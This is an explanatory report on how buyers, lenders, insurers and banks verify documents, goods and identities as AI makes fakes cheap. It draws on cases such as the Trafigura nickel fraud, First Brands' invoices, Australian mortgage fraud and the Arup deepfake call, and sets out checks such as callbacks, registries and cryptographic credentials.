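Recovery also seems to depend on buyers believing the fakes are gone. Police seized the fake Giacomettis, and a court sent the dealers to prison. Fake paperwork that AI can produce cheaply is harder to remove, because arresting one forger doesn't stop others from making it. If doubt about documents becomes permanent, the discount on poorly documented works may not fade as it did after past scandals.

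### How much is a documented history worth?

Li and colleagues also measured what buyers pay for a documented history when there has been no scandal. They analysed the catalogue entries for 1.1 million auction sales, allowing for the artist, size, medium, subject, auction house and date. The last column of the table assumes that buyers pay the premium only to avoid worthless fakes, and gives a rough calculation of how common fakes would then have to be among works without that documentation.

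| Information in the catalogue | Price premium | Share of fakes that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Past owners | 20.7% | 17% |
| Exhibitions | 41.9% | 30% |
| Mentions in art books and catalogues | 53.5% | 35% |
| Certificates | 13.9% | 12% |

Li and colleagues cite a former director of the Museum of Modern Art who estimated that fakes make up as much as 40% of the high-end art market, and a Geneva laboratory's claim that over half of the works in circulation are forged or misattributed. But owners mostly send a laboratory pictures that somebody already doubts, so its experience is weak evidence of how common fakes are in the whole market.

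The premiums almost certainly reflect other factors too. Museums choose better pictures to exhibit, and scholars write about more important ones. Some buyers also pay for a link to a famous owner, as they do with a celebrity's sweater. Pictures once owned by a well-known sportsperson sold for 50.1% more, compared with 24.4% for those from a prominent collector, though collectors presumably know more about art.

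In 2012 Christie's began requiring every seller to provide a detailed ownership history, which allows a cleaner comparison. Li and colleagues estimate that prices at Christie's rose by 37% after the change relative to those at Sotheby's, a similar auction house in most other ways. But the rule may also have sent sellers of poorly documented works elsewhere, leaving Christie's with better ones. Part of the 37% would then reflect a change in what Christie's sold.

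Even before AI could produce certificates in large numbers, they carried the smallest premium. Exhibitions and books carried the largest, and a buyer can confirm those with a museum or library. This difference will probably grow if AI makes buyers distrust private papers.

### Luxury goods and fakes that fool nobody

Counterfeit luxury goods can be deceptive or non-deceptive. A shopper who pays full price for a fake handbag thinks it's real, like the buyer of a fake Rothko, but someone who pays $100 for the same bag at a market stall usually knows it's fake.

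Grossman and Shapiro use blue jeans to model deceptive counterfeits. Buyers can't judge the quality of the jeans until they have worn them. A brand keeps its quality high because its reputation lets it charge more than the jeans cost to make. Fakes can damage that reputation, because a buyer whose fake pair falls apart may blame the brand.

The brand's best response to counterfeiting depends on how much higher quality helps customs officers tell its jeans from fakes. If it helps a lot, the brand raises quality and price. Otherwise, it lowers both to make copying less profitable, so counterfeiting can make the genuine product worse.

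In a 1988 companion paper, *Foreign Counterfeiting of Status Goods*, Grossman and Shapiro studied fakes that don't fool their buyers. These fakes can still harm owners of the real thing because they fool onlookers. A handbag might be worth $2,000 to its owner, $500 for the bag itself and $1,500 for the impression of wealth it makes. If there is one fake for every genuine bag and onlookers can't tell them apart, the impression might be worth only half as much. The genuine bag would then be worth $1,250.

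Grossman and Shapiro don't treat all such counterfeiting as a loss to society, because the buyer of a fake gets $750 worth of status cheaply. The brand and people who already own the genuine bag bear the loss, which will be small if the people those owners want to impress can recognise a fake.

Authentication helps much less with this problem. A certificate or scannable digital product passport protects the next buyer but doesn't change the impression the bag makes in the street. Someone who buys a luxury good mainly for status therefore has to consider how many convincing copies other people are carrying, even if their own is certainly genuine.

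### How large is the trade in fakes?

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, by the OECD and the EU Intellectual Property Office. It puts international trade in counterfeit and pirated goods at $467 billion in 2021, or up to 2.3% of world imports. The 2019 figure was $464 billion, or 2.5% of a smaller total. For the European Union alone, the 2021 estimate is $117 billion, or up to 4.7% of imports.

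Nobody can observe the trade in fakes directly, so the estimate starts with customs seizures. Analysts compare these with ordinary trade to work out which economies and types of product are most likely to be sources of fakes. This gives only relative likelihoods. To convert them into dollars, analysts must assume a maximum share of fakes in the riskiest trade, so the result is an upper estimate.

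Customs seizures of fakes depend on where officers look. Clothing, footwear and leather goods made up 62% of seized goods, according to OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025). That share may partly reflect how easy fake trainers are to recognise. Shipments of fewer than ten items rose from 61% of seizures in 2017–19 to 79% in 2020–21. Counterfeiters may have switched to small parcels, or officers may have opened more of them.

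The estimate also misses fakes that never cross a border, and counterfeiters increasingly import parts or packaging and assemble the goods near their customers. It doesn't separate fakes that people bought knowingly from those that deceived them. The data stop in 2021, before AI could write a convincing receipt or product listing for almost nothing, so they can't show whether AI has increased the trade.

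### Graded cards and certified watches

Trading card grading companies examine a card, score its condition and seal it in a plastic case. Graded cards often sell for far more than ungraded copies of the same card, but much of the price difference comes from things other than the company's examination.

Suppose an ungraded card sells for $100 and one with the top grade for $400. Grading costs $25. If one submitted card in four gets the top grade and the others then sell for $90, graded cards sell for $167.50 on average, or $142.50 after the fee. Grading gains the average owner $42.50, although the price gap is $300. Most of the gap exists because cards in perfect condition are scarce.

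Owners also send in for grading the cards they think will score well, so buyers are as suspicious of an ungraded card as they are of an untested picture. The ungraded card's price is low partly because grading is available.

A check is also worth more to some buyers than to others. In field experiments with sports cards, Jin, Kato and List (2010) found that grades from the first professional grading company gave inexperienced traders new information but gave experienced dealers little. A dealer who can judge a card unaided has little reason to pay for someone else's opinion, except to persuade the next buyer.

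The price of a certified used watch often includes servicing, a warranty, the right to return it and the dealer's profit. A fairer comparison would be between two watches of the same model, age and condition from the same dealer, both serviced, with only one certified as genuine. Such pairs are rare because few dealers want to sell a watch they won't vouch for.

A buyer can get a more useful figure by asking what an independent watchmaker would charge to open and inspect the watch before the sale. If the inspection costs $150 and a certified watch costs $1,000 more than an uncertified one, the warranty, the service and the dealer's promise to take the watch back have to be worth the other $850.

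## Checking commodities, loans and insurance claims that rest on documents

A buyer can have a watchmaker open a watch before paying for it, but companies that buy metal by the shipload, or lend against it, often never see the metal. They pay based on documents, as do many mortgage lenders and insurers. AI has made those documents cheap to fake, but several of the biggest known losses came from frauds that began before it did. Those frauds show which checks people were skipping.

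### What each document entitles its holder to

A trader can sell nickel in a Rotterdam warehouse without moving it. The trader gives the buyer a *warehouse receipt*, which entitles the buyer to collect the metal. For metal at sea, the trader uses a *bill of lading* instead. The carrier issues it on taking the cargo and normally releases the cargo only to someone who presents the original.

An invoice entitles its owner to money from a customer. Companies that don't want to wait for the money often sell their invoices to a financier at a discount, a practice called *factoring*.

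| Document | Who issues it | What its holder can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse receipt | The warehouse | The stored goods |
| Exchange warrant | An approved warehouse, through the exchange | A particular lot of metal |
| Bill of lading | The carrier | The cargo, on arrival |
| Invoice | The seller | Payment from the customer |
| Certificate of analysis | The producer or a laboratory | Nothing, since it is only evidence of what the goods contain |

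The issuer of a document often hasn't checked what it describes. A carrier that picks up a sealed container usually copies the sender's description of the contents onto the bill of lading. The bill is then good evidence that a container is on the ship, but poor evidence of what is in it.

### How the gold market avoids testing every bar

An *assay*, in which a laboratory analyses a small sample, can measure the gold in a bar to within a few parts in ten thousand. Assaying every bar at every sale would be slow, so the wholesale market in London mostly relies on testing refiners. The London Bullion Market Association keeps a list of refiners whose bars its members accept. To get on the list, a refiner needs a track record and must submit bars for independent assay. The association keeps checking its work afterwards.

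Each bar carries the refiner's stamp, a serial number and its purity, and stays in approved vaults. If it leaves them, somebody usually has to test it again or melt it down before it can return. Buyers can rely on a test from years ago because custody has been unbroken since.

An investor also needs to know what kind of claim they hold. *Allocated* gold means particular bars, which belong to the investor even if the dealer goes bankrupt. With *unallocated* gold, the investor has only a claim on the dealer, and an assay can't show whether the dealer can pay.

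In 2019 Reuters reported that gold bars with forged Swiss refiners' stamps had turned up in JPMorgan's vaults. The gold was very pure, and the stamps were probably meant to hide that it came from sources reputable refiners would refuse. The bars would have passed an assay, which tests gold's purity but not its origin.

According to Chinese press reports, lenders to Kingold, a jewellery company in Wuhan, found in 2020 that some of the gold bars they had in storage as collateral were gilded copper. Kingold's chairman denied that anything was wrong. Safe storage protects lenders only if somebody has properly tested the bars first.

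### Metal that was missing or pledged twice

Dezheng Resources, a Chinese aluminium company, borrowed against metal at the ports of Qingdao and Penglai until its fraud came to light in 2014. Caixin Global's *Dezheng Founder Gets 23 Years in Prison Over Port Forgery Scandal* (2018) reports that a court later found its founder, Chen Jihong, and several senior staff guilty of forging and duplicating warehouse receipts. In 18 months the company raised 12.3 billion yuan ($1.78 billion) on fake receipts or certificates. It raised another 3.6 billion yuan from 13 banks by pledging the same cargoes repeatedly, according to GTR's *Qingdao fraud probe ends with jail term*.

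A warehouse's confirmation of a receipt is weak evidence if the borrower runs the warehouse. Burton and Wong reported in 2014 that investigators were examining whether a Dezheng subsidiary had obtained several receipts because an affiliate managed logistics in part of the port, so banks that asked the port about a receipt might not have learned the truth. In a later case, a Chinese court sentenced the aluminium trader Chen Xi to life in prison for a scheme that caused over $1 billion in losses. Gulf News' *Fake inventories sold* reports that he had controlled warehousing firms as well as trading houses.

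When several people hold receipts for the same metal, the first to arrive may get it. Traders told Burton and Wong that at least two trading houses moved metal out of Qingdao as soon as the news broke. CITIC Resources, another company with a claim, said a court had been unable to secure more than 100,000 tonnes of alumina there.

The London Metal Exchange (LME) has largely removed the risk of forged paper. It creates its own warrants and transfers them digitally, as Mining Weekly's *LME finds some nickel underlying its contracts is missing* explains, but it relies on warehouses to check the metal. In March 2023 it cancelled nine warrants for 54 tonnes of nickel at a Rotterdam warehouse. The bags contained stones, according to people quoted by Reuters in *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (Kitco, 2023).

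Weighing the bags would have been enough to show that something was wrong. In its notice *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023), the London Metal Exchange (LME) says the problem was evident from the weight of the bags, among other things, and reminds warehouses that they must weigh all metal before it goes on warrant. But warehouses typically weighed bags only on arrival, according to Engineering News' *LME to require warehouses to feel their nickel bags after heist*, so the stones in the nickel bags went unnoticed for a long time. Either that first check failed or somebody swapped the contents later.

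The exchange then had every bag of nickel on warrant inspected and found no other bags of stones, as LME's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023) confirms, which is good evidence that the problem was rare. JPMorgan had valid digital title to the 54 tonnes, but the title could not show whether the bags held nickel or stones.

**Trafigura's containers.** The commodity trader Trafigura disclosed a much larger loss in February 2023. It had paid about $500 million for 107 cargoes of supposedly high-grade nickel from companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta. A typical contract required it to pay 90% of the provisional price within three business days of the invoice, once it had the bill of lading, the invoice, a certificate of analysis and an insurance certificate. The judge in *Trafigura v Gupta*, Saini (2026), found that this was a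 fraud. Trafigura sold the contents of 91 of the cargoes, nearly all low-value metal such as stainless steel, for about 2% of what it had paid.

Trafigura had financed such shipments since 2018 but didn't open any containers until November 2022, according to GTR's *In-depth*. When Trafigura asked for inspections, Gupta repeatedly warned that they would interrupt sales to his customers, and Trafigura's traders held back to protect the relationship with him. Taking out a container, inspecting it and resealing it takes one or two weeks, but the expense of an inspection can't have been the main obstacle, since the average cargo cost about $4.7 million.

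Gupta's side agreed to have two cargoes inspected by a firm it chose, which Indian authorities had already penalised for false statements in its certificates. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, Gupta's trader objected, and Saini concluded that the plan had been to obtain a false report. A buyer therefore can't rely on an inspection if the seller picks the inspector.

Saini rejected Gupta's argument that Trafigura's own traders had proposed the scheme. The High Court refused Gupta permission to appeal, according to NDTV's *Indian Businessman Refused Permission To Appeal In Trafigura Nickel Fraud Suit*. A Dubai court had convicted him of forgery in 2024, but he was acquitted on appeal, according to GTR's *Gupta was convicted, then acquitted, in Dubai over Trafigura fraud*.

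Lenders against goods can tolerate very few fakes at low interest rates. Gupta described the deals as loans at about 5% annual interest, which would earn 1.25 on every 100 lent over a three-month voyage. If a fake cargo is steel instead of nickel and the lender recovers only 2 of every 100 lent, the lender loses money overall once about 1.3% of cargoes are fake and the borrower doesn't buy them back. A picture dealer, by contrast, can take 5% off the price to allow for fakes.

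### First Brands and its invoices

Private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-bank firms, has had a similar problem with invoices. First Brands, an American car-parts company, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025 with $12 million in cash and over $9 billion in liabilities. Prosecutors have charged its founder, Patrick James, and his brother Edward with fraud. *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) alleges that the brothers had staff sell financiers invoices for sales that never happened, inflate other invoices and pledge some collateral two or three times.

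Both James brothers have pleaded not guilty, and the charges against them were still only allegations in September 2026, according to Nelson Mullins' *First Brands After Conversion* (2026). Two other former executives have pleaded guilty. Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026) reports that one, Peter Brumbergs, told a judge he had inflated invoices and double-pledged collateral. The other is the former finance chief, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Ex-CFO Pleads Guilty, Turns on James Brothers* (2026). So it is fairly safe to believe that there was a fraud, but too early to say that the James brothers ran it.

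There is no sign that AI played any part in the First Brands case. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention it, and the alleged fraud began in 2018. GTR's *Weaknesses in US factoring programmes “critical” to First Brands alleged fraud* describes the report of a court-appointed examiner, who found evidence of "widespread fraud". American financiers relied on spreadsheets that First Brands had prepared by hand and typically never saw the invoices behind them, so better fake invoices would hardly have helped.

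Witnesses told the examiner that financiers in Europe were usually banks, and that many drew data directly from a company's accounting system. European teams at Citi and BBVA turned First Brands down because of concerns about the information it gave them. One financing company got invoices straight from a junior employee, and its auditor found "huge" discrepancies, according to GTR's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder*. The indictment alleges that Patrick James then had emails from certain outsiders restricted to an inner circle, so that no junior employee would accidentally give a lender accurate information.

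First Brands also collected its customers' payments itself and passed them on to the financiers. This let it repay one financier with money from new factoring, so an invoice that no customer would pay could look as though a customer had paid it. If customers pay the financier directly, a fake invoice shows up as a missing payment.

Some of these arrangements charged First Brands 20–30%. At 25%, a lender can lose a fifth of its money to fake invoices and still break even. But few healthy companies will pay 25% to get their money early, so a high rate tends to attract the borrowers with the worst invoices, which is the lemons problem again with the lender as the buyer.

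Tricolor, a bankrupt American car lender, is another case besides First Brands. Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse* reports that a former executive has pleaded guilty over what prosecutors call a yearslong scheme to defraud the company's lenders and investors.

### AI-made loan files

The evidence that AI-generated documents have reached lenders is better for Australian mortgages. Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, reportedly suspects that customers obtained about A$1 billion of home loans by fraud, some of them with AI-generated documents (Walsh, *Commonwealth Bank investigates suspected AI home loan fraud*). The figure comes from sources quoted in the Australian Financial Review. The bank reported itself to the police and the corporate regulator after reviewing its lending (MPA, *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*).

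In August 2026 AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, announced the results of a joint analysis of data from ten major banks. Its announcement, *Fintel Alliance uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud across major lenders*, reports potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect loans involving inflated incomes, misrepresented jobs and falsified documents.

These two figures are hard to reconcile, since A$1 billion at one bank is more than hundreds of millions across ten. The bank and the agency may have used different definitions of a suspect loan or looked at different years. Both figures are for suspected fraud, and neither shows how much of it involved AI. AUSTRAC's announcement doesn't mention AI.

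The strongest claims about AI come from a vendor, Experian. Its fraud chief told Tchetchenian that fake documents became much more convincing after a new image generator came out in November, and that mortgages and vehicle finance were the most exposed. These claims are believable, but he gave no count of fake documents.

People inside the lending process may matter as much as the software. AUSTRAC found the same brokers, accountants and law firms recurring across suspect applications, and two whistleblowers helped Commonwealth Bank discover its problem. *Mortgage fraud* (Rigby and Shackell, 2026) lists AI-generated documents, broker misconduct and malicious insiders as causes. A broker who finds a fake payslip that works can reuse it on many applications, and each bank sees only the applications it receives.

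A bank may also recover the money it lent on a suspect mortgage. Suppose it lends A$800,000 on a house worth A$1 million to somebody with a fake payslip. If the borrower stops paying and the house sells for A$900,000, the bank gets its money back. In some of AUSTRAC's cases, offshore or third-party money was covering the repayments. Because the houses exist, unlike Trafigura's nickel, a billion dollars of suspect loans may lead to fairly small losses unless house prices fall or the valuations were fake too.

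### Insurance claims

An insurer has no asset to sell if a claim turns out to be false. UK insurers detected £1.16 billion of fraudulent general insurance claims in 2024, according to Association of British Insurers figures reported by Insurance Times. The number of cases rose 12% from the year before to 98,400, and they averaged about £11,800 each.

The £1.16 billion figure is based on detected cases, which makes it better than a survey or a vendor's guess. But it covers every kind of fraud, from staged car crashes to small exaggerations, and doesn't separate out AI, so it doesn't show what AI fraud costs. Some of the rise may come from better detection. Matt Gilham, a fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that nobody consistently measures how common fake evidence is.

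Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) shows how AI can turn a photograph of minor damage to a car or a room into one of serious damage. The law firm suggests that insurers visit more often and ask for photographs from several angles, original files or a live video call in which an adjuster directs the camera. Several photographs probably add little protection now, because AI can make a consistent set. Original files help only if the insurer keeps them intact, and Gilham points out that some insurers' systems strip out the metadata that checking software needs.

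A visit is the most reliable of these checks, but Jon Bethell, an insurance broker, told Insurance Times that insurers can't afford one for every £2,000 claim. Suppose a visit costs £200 and always exposes a fake. Making one for every £2,000 claim saves money only if more than 10% of them are fake. For £20,000 claims, the threshold is 1%. Cheap fabrication therefore does the most harm among small claims, where visits are less likely to be worth the cost.

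Random visits could deter people from exaggerating claims, but the insurer would need to make a lot of them. Many policies become void if the customer lies about a claim, so somebody with £5,000 of real damage who claims £7,000 risks losing the £5,000. They still gain on average unless the insurer catches more than 29% of such claims. According to Debevoise, insurers often pay the genuine part when they can't prove fraud conclusively, in which case the customer loses nothing by lying. Somebody who has invented the whole loss also has no genuine claim to lose, so the threat doesn't deter them.

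Insurers face the liar's dividend too. Gilham says some claimants have started to dismiss an insurer's own digital evidence as AI-made.

### What each check can catch

People usually rank the four main ways to check a claim that rests on documents from weakest to strongest: inspecting the document, asking its issuer, consulting a registry, and inspecting the goods. This ranking is roughly right for fake goods but misleading for genuine goods that somebody has pledged twice.

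| Check | Goods that are missing or not as described | Genuine goods pledged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the document | Catches careless forgeries | Rarely helps |
| Ask the issuer | Works if the issuer is honest and has looked | Works if the issuer tracks who holds a claim |
| Consult a registry | Usually doesn't help | Works if the other lender registered its claim |
| Inspect the goods | Works | Doesn't help |

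**Inspecting the document** is the check that AI has weakened most. It still catches careless work, such as the insurance claim in which every painting had the same description. For large sums, it is now nearly worthless unless combined with one of the other checks.

**Asking the issuer** exposes a forged document, as long as the lender finds the issuer's contact details independently. For an invoice, the person to ask is the customer who supposedly owes the money. For a payslip, it is the employer or, better still, the tax office, since a fake employer can confirm a fake payslip. Australian banking associations now support data sharing with the tax office, according to Broker Daily's *Banking associations back ATO data sharing after AUSTRAC fraud probe*. The check fails when the issuer is part of the fraud or doesn't know whether what the document says is true. A carrier could have confirmed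 many of Trafigura's bills of lading without knowing what was in the containers.

**A registry** records who has a claim on an asset, so a second lender can see the first one's claim. The United States has long had public registries of lenders' claims on company property, but an entry often covers a whole class of assets, such as all of a company's invoices, without identifying each one. In 2020, after several trade-finance frauds, banks in Singapore began building a registry of individual transactions. It warns a bank when another bank has already financed the same transaction.

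A registry protects only the lenders who use it. Nelson Mullins says no single account reconciled all of First Brands' debts, lenders and pledges, and recommends giving each asset an identifier that is unique across all of a borrower's lenders.

**Inspecting the goods** is the only one of these checks that would reliably have exposed the false nickel. But the result goes out of date unless someone trustworthy then guards the goods. Inspection also doesn't reveal other people's claims to them. In two of Trafigura's trades, the cargo was allegedly real nickel, but the seller had a second set of bills issued to another buyer. An inspector would have found the cargo that the documents described.

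A lender who can afford only two checks on a cargo should inspect the goods and search a registry. For invoices, the lender should confirm each debt with the customer and have the customer pay the lender directly.

A lender can inspect a random sample of a seller's cargoes instead of all of them, as long as the seller doesn't know in advance which ones the lender will open. If 30% of the cargoes are fake, opening ten at random will reveal at least one fake about 97% of the time. In Trafigura's case, where nearly all the cargoes in dispute were worthless, opening one or two would probably have been enough.

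### Electronic bills of lading

A paper bill of lading works because only one person can hold the original at a time. An ordinary computer file can't replace it, since anyone can copy the file perfectly. An *electronic transferable record* is a digital document kept in a system that lets only one person control it at a time. A holder who transfers the record loses control of it. The system may use digital signatures to show who approved each transfer, but exclusive control makes the record a substitute for paper.

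Many countries had to change their laws before electronic trade documents could work, because courts had tied the rights in these documents to possession of a physical thing. In 2017 the United Nations trade-law commission published a model law that treats exclusive control of an electronic record as equivalent to possession. Singapore adopted a version in 2021. Britain's Electronic Trade Documents Act, which took effect in September 2023, gives electronic bills of lading and warehouse receipts the same legal force as paper ones if the system behind them is reliable. The Act matters well beyond Britain because so many shipping contracts use English law.

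Use of electronic bills of lading is growing slowly. In 2023 nine of the largest container lines promised to make half their bills electronic within five years and all of them by 2030. In 2024, according to industry counts, fewer than 10% of container bills were electronic. A company can't switch alone because the seller, the carrier, the buyer and their banks all have to accept the same record, and the countries at both ends of the shipment need laws that recognise it.

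AI strengthens the case for switching to electronic bills, because a forger can now make a convincing paper bill for almost nothing but can't use an image generator to take control of an electronic one. Still, electronic bills would have prevented only a small part of Trafigura's loss. Five of the 107 trades involved competing bills for the same cargo, which a single controlled record could have stopped. In nearly all the others, the problem was what the containers held, and an electronic bill would have shown whatever description the sender entered.

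An independent inspector's signed report, attached to the electronic bill, would help with that if the buyer chose the inspector and the container stayed sealed afterward.

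## Checking who is on the other side of a deal

An inspector's signed report protects a buyer only if the inspector really signed it. People who do business remotely have long relied on a familiar voice, a face on a video call or a scanned passport to identify each other. AI can now fake all of these for almost nothing.

### Four questions that identity checks confuse

Checking somebody's identity can mean answering any of four questions, and a check that answers one may be useless for the others.

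| Question | Who needs to know | A check that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a person? | A website that allows one free trial each | A credential that its issuer gives each person only once |
| Is it a particular person? | A bank opening an account | Comparing a face with a passport at a branch |
| Is it the same person as before? | A bank whose customer logs in again | A secret key on the customer's phone |
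| May they act for this firm? | A supplier that receives a large order | Asking the firm, through a contact the supplier already had |

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant used a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph, and his face matched the photograph in four video interviews. The background check came back clean because the American whose identity he used had a clean record. KnowBe4 knew that the applicant was a person, and the same one each time, but it never established that he was that American.

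The FBI (2026) says in its annual report on internet crime that complaints led it to dozens of companies deceived by North Korea's scheme, which reportedly involves thousands of workers. It also describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips don't quite match the voice, a clue that better software will remove.

A correct identity check can still fail to prevent fraud. In March 2025 a property buyer in Missouri received emailed instructions, supposedly from the company handling the sale, to wire more than $1.3 million to an account. The FBI learned that the account's owner was also a scam victim, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A bank could have confirmed the owner's identity from a passport without detecting the scam.

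### What cheap fakes do to remote checks

Many banks let people open accounts remotely by submitting a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. The applicant supplies both pictures, so a match between them is weak evidence of identity if AI may have made both. Live video was stronger evidence when few people could change their face in real time.

As with forged pictures, cheap fakes let criminals keep trying, so a bank that catches 99% of the fakes can still end up with many fraudulent accounts.

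The US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN (2024), warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often found the fakes only when they rechecked the documents or noticed odd activity, such as money leaving as soon as it arrived.

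In a 2024 alert, FinCEN recommended live video and audio checks but acknowledged that criminals might be able to generate the responses. It hoped those responses would contain inconsistencies, which was more reasonable then than it is now. The alert gives no totals, so it shows that the method sometimes worked but not how often.

The British engineering firm Arup suffered the best-known loss to a deepfake call. According to Dezeen, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. On a video call, AI imitations of the officer and several colleagues then asked him to make 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. He had been suspicious at first, Fortune (2024) reports, but put his doubts aside and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Police received a report on 29 January 2024 (Hong Kong Free Press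 (2024)), and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim (South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*).

The employee discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters. Doing that before he ordered the transfers would have taken one telephone call. Better identity checks at the bank would probably not have helped, because a genuine employee ordered the transfers, and it was he who needed a way to check who he was dealing with.

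### What the official loss figures count

The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to its internet crime centre that year. PPC Land explains that a complaint counts as AI-related if the person making it mentions AI, so the figures miss victims who never realised that a voice or face was fake. They may also include cases without any fakery, because investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the losses and some of those scammers may merely have advertised an AI trading system.

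Businesses reported a little over $30 million in losses to AI-assisted *business email compromise*, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. That is about 1% of the $3.05 billion in total losses to business email compromise. The true share is surely higher, since people have little reason to suspect AI when they receive a well-written email. But total losses to business email compromise rose only 3% between 2023 and 2025, even though AI improved enormously. Over the same two years, losses to people posing as government officials doubled to $798 million. The difference may be partly because firms often have a second person check a payment, while a pensioner at home usually doesn't.

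British figures show the same pattern. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), but losses to fake invoices, fake chief executives and other impersonators fell to record lows. These scams now make up less than a quarter of the money that victims themselves send to fraudsters, down from more than half in 2020, Payment Expert (2026) reports. Losses grew for investment scams and purchase scams, including deposits on holiday rentals that didn't exist.

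UK Finance credits the industry's spending on prevention, which is plausible, though a trade body has an interest in saying so. Since 2020 large British banks have compared the name a payer types with the name on the receiving account. This check works however convincing the caller is, because it tests the account and not the caller's story. Since October 2024 these banks have also had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 each, which gives them a strong reason to stop fraud.

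### Checking an instruction to pay

The simplest defence is to call the supposed sender on a number from a contract or an earlier deal, not from the message itself. When a call costs £10 in staff time and the payment is £50,000, calling pays for itself if more than one such instruction in 5,000 is false.

A similar query between banks saved an Oregon city government $6 million in April 2025. The city had wired the money to the account from the Missouri case, which the receiving bank had already frozen. That bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

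A callback can fail if a criminal has taken over the telephone number. This seems uncommon, since the FBI's 2025 figures show only $17 million in reported losses to such takeovers. More often, employees probably skip the call because someone posing as the boss seems rushed and wants secrecy. A firm therefore has to make the call compulsory, and real bosses have to accept it. A new customer is harder to check because the firm has no known number to call.

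Delaying even a large payment for a day costs little. At 5% annual interest, holding Arup's $25.6 million for a day would have cost about $3,500. Once a payment is stolen, the victim may not get it back. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen transfers and saved 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. Victims had presumably reported many of these thefts quickly, so the usual recovery rate is probably lower. However, a delay can lose a genuine deal, and it only helps if somebody uses the time to check who is asking for the money.

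Many firms also require two people to approve a large payment, which takes a few minutes of the second person's time. If a fake fools each approver one time in five and they judge independently, it fools both only one time in 25. If the second approver trusts the first, or joins the same video call, the chance of fooling both stays close to one in five. The fake Arup call was full of apparent colleagues, so another employee on it might have been fooled too. Making the second approver responsible for the callback would avoid this problem.

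### Enrolling people and firms

The strongest routine way to verify someone's identity is to meet them once and examine their documents. The bank or employer then links that person to a phone number or key for later checks. For a remote employee, the meeting might require a $500 trip, which is small next to a year's salary. But that is far more than a bank earns from a basic account, and some honest customers can't travel.

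Meeting someone once doesn't show who does the work afterwards. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. An accomplice could also attend the enrolment meeting, so the employer has to check from time to time that the person it met is the one working.

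A bank can check a customer's identity repeatedly with little effort if the customer's device holds a credential. The device, either a phone or a separate security key, stores a secret key that never leaves it. When the customer logs in, the bank sends a random number and the device signs it. The bank then checks this *digital signature*, a code that shows which key signed a message and that the message hasn't changed since. A criminal who can imitate the customer's voice perfectly still lacks the device. Most phones can do this already, and a separate security key costs roughly $30.

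The weak point is usually recovery. People lose phones, and if the help desk registers a new one for anybody who sounds like the customer, a cloned voice is enough to get into the account. The bank can insist on a branch visit, but then a customer whose phone disappears abroad may be unable to pay for a hotel. A key also doesn't stop people from approving the wrong payment on their own device, which is roughly what happened at Arup.

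None of this shows that a person is authorized to act for a firm. A public registry of companies can at least show that the firm exists, where its office is and who its directors are. In Britain anyone can look this up for free, but the registry did not require directors to verify their identities until November 2025.

Registries also list few of the people who sign contracts. If someone calls a supplier as a firm's sales manager and orders £2 million of steel, the registry won't show whether the caller is that manager or whether the manager may spend that much. The supplier still has to ask the firm, but can use the address in the registry instead of one the caller supplied.

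### Digital wallets and selective disclosure

A *digital identity wallet* is an app that holds credentials signed by an issuer, such as a government or university, and presents them using a key on the phone. Many wallets offer *selective disclosure*, which lets the user prove one fact from a credential without revealing the rest.

In one common design, the issuer adds a random number to each item on an identity card, such as the name, the address or a statement that the holder is over 18. It then turns each item and its number into a short code that nobody can reverse, and signs the list of codes. To buy wine, the user sends the shop the signed list, the over-18 statement and that statement's random number. The shop recomputes the code, finds it on the list and checks the issuer's signature, without learning the user's name or address. The wallet app on the user's phone also signs a fresh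 random number from the shop, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without the phone.

The same method could let a landlord confirm a tenant's income from data the tax office has signed, without seeing the rest of the tax return. AI can produce a perfect-looking payslip, but it can't forge the tax office's signature unless somebody steals the signing key or breaks the cryptography.

If two shops compare the signed lists they received, they can work out that they served the same person, even if neither learned a name. The issuer can prevent this by giving the user many single-use credentials, but a shop and the issuer could still identify the user by comparing records. Newer cryptographic methods prevent both kinds of matching by letting the user prove that they have a valid signature without showing it. A group of cryptographers urged the European Commission to adopt such methods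 in 2024.

### Where the EU wallet stands

EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quoted Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, who said practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still developing the certification requirements at the time.

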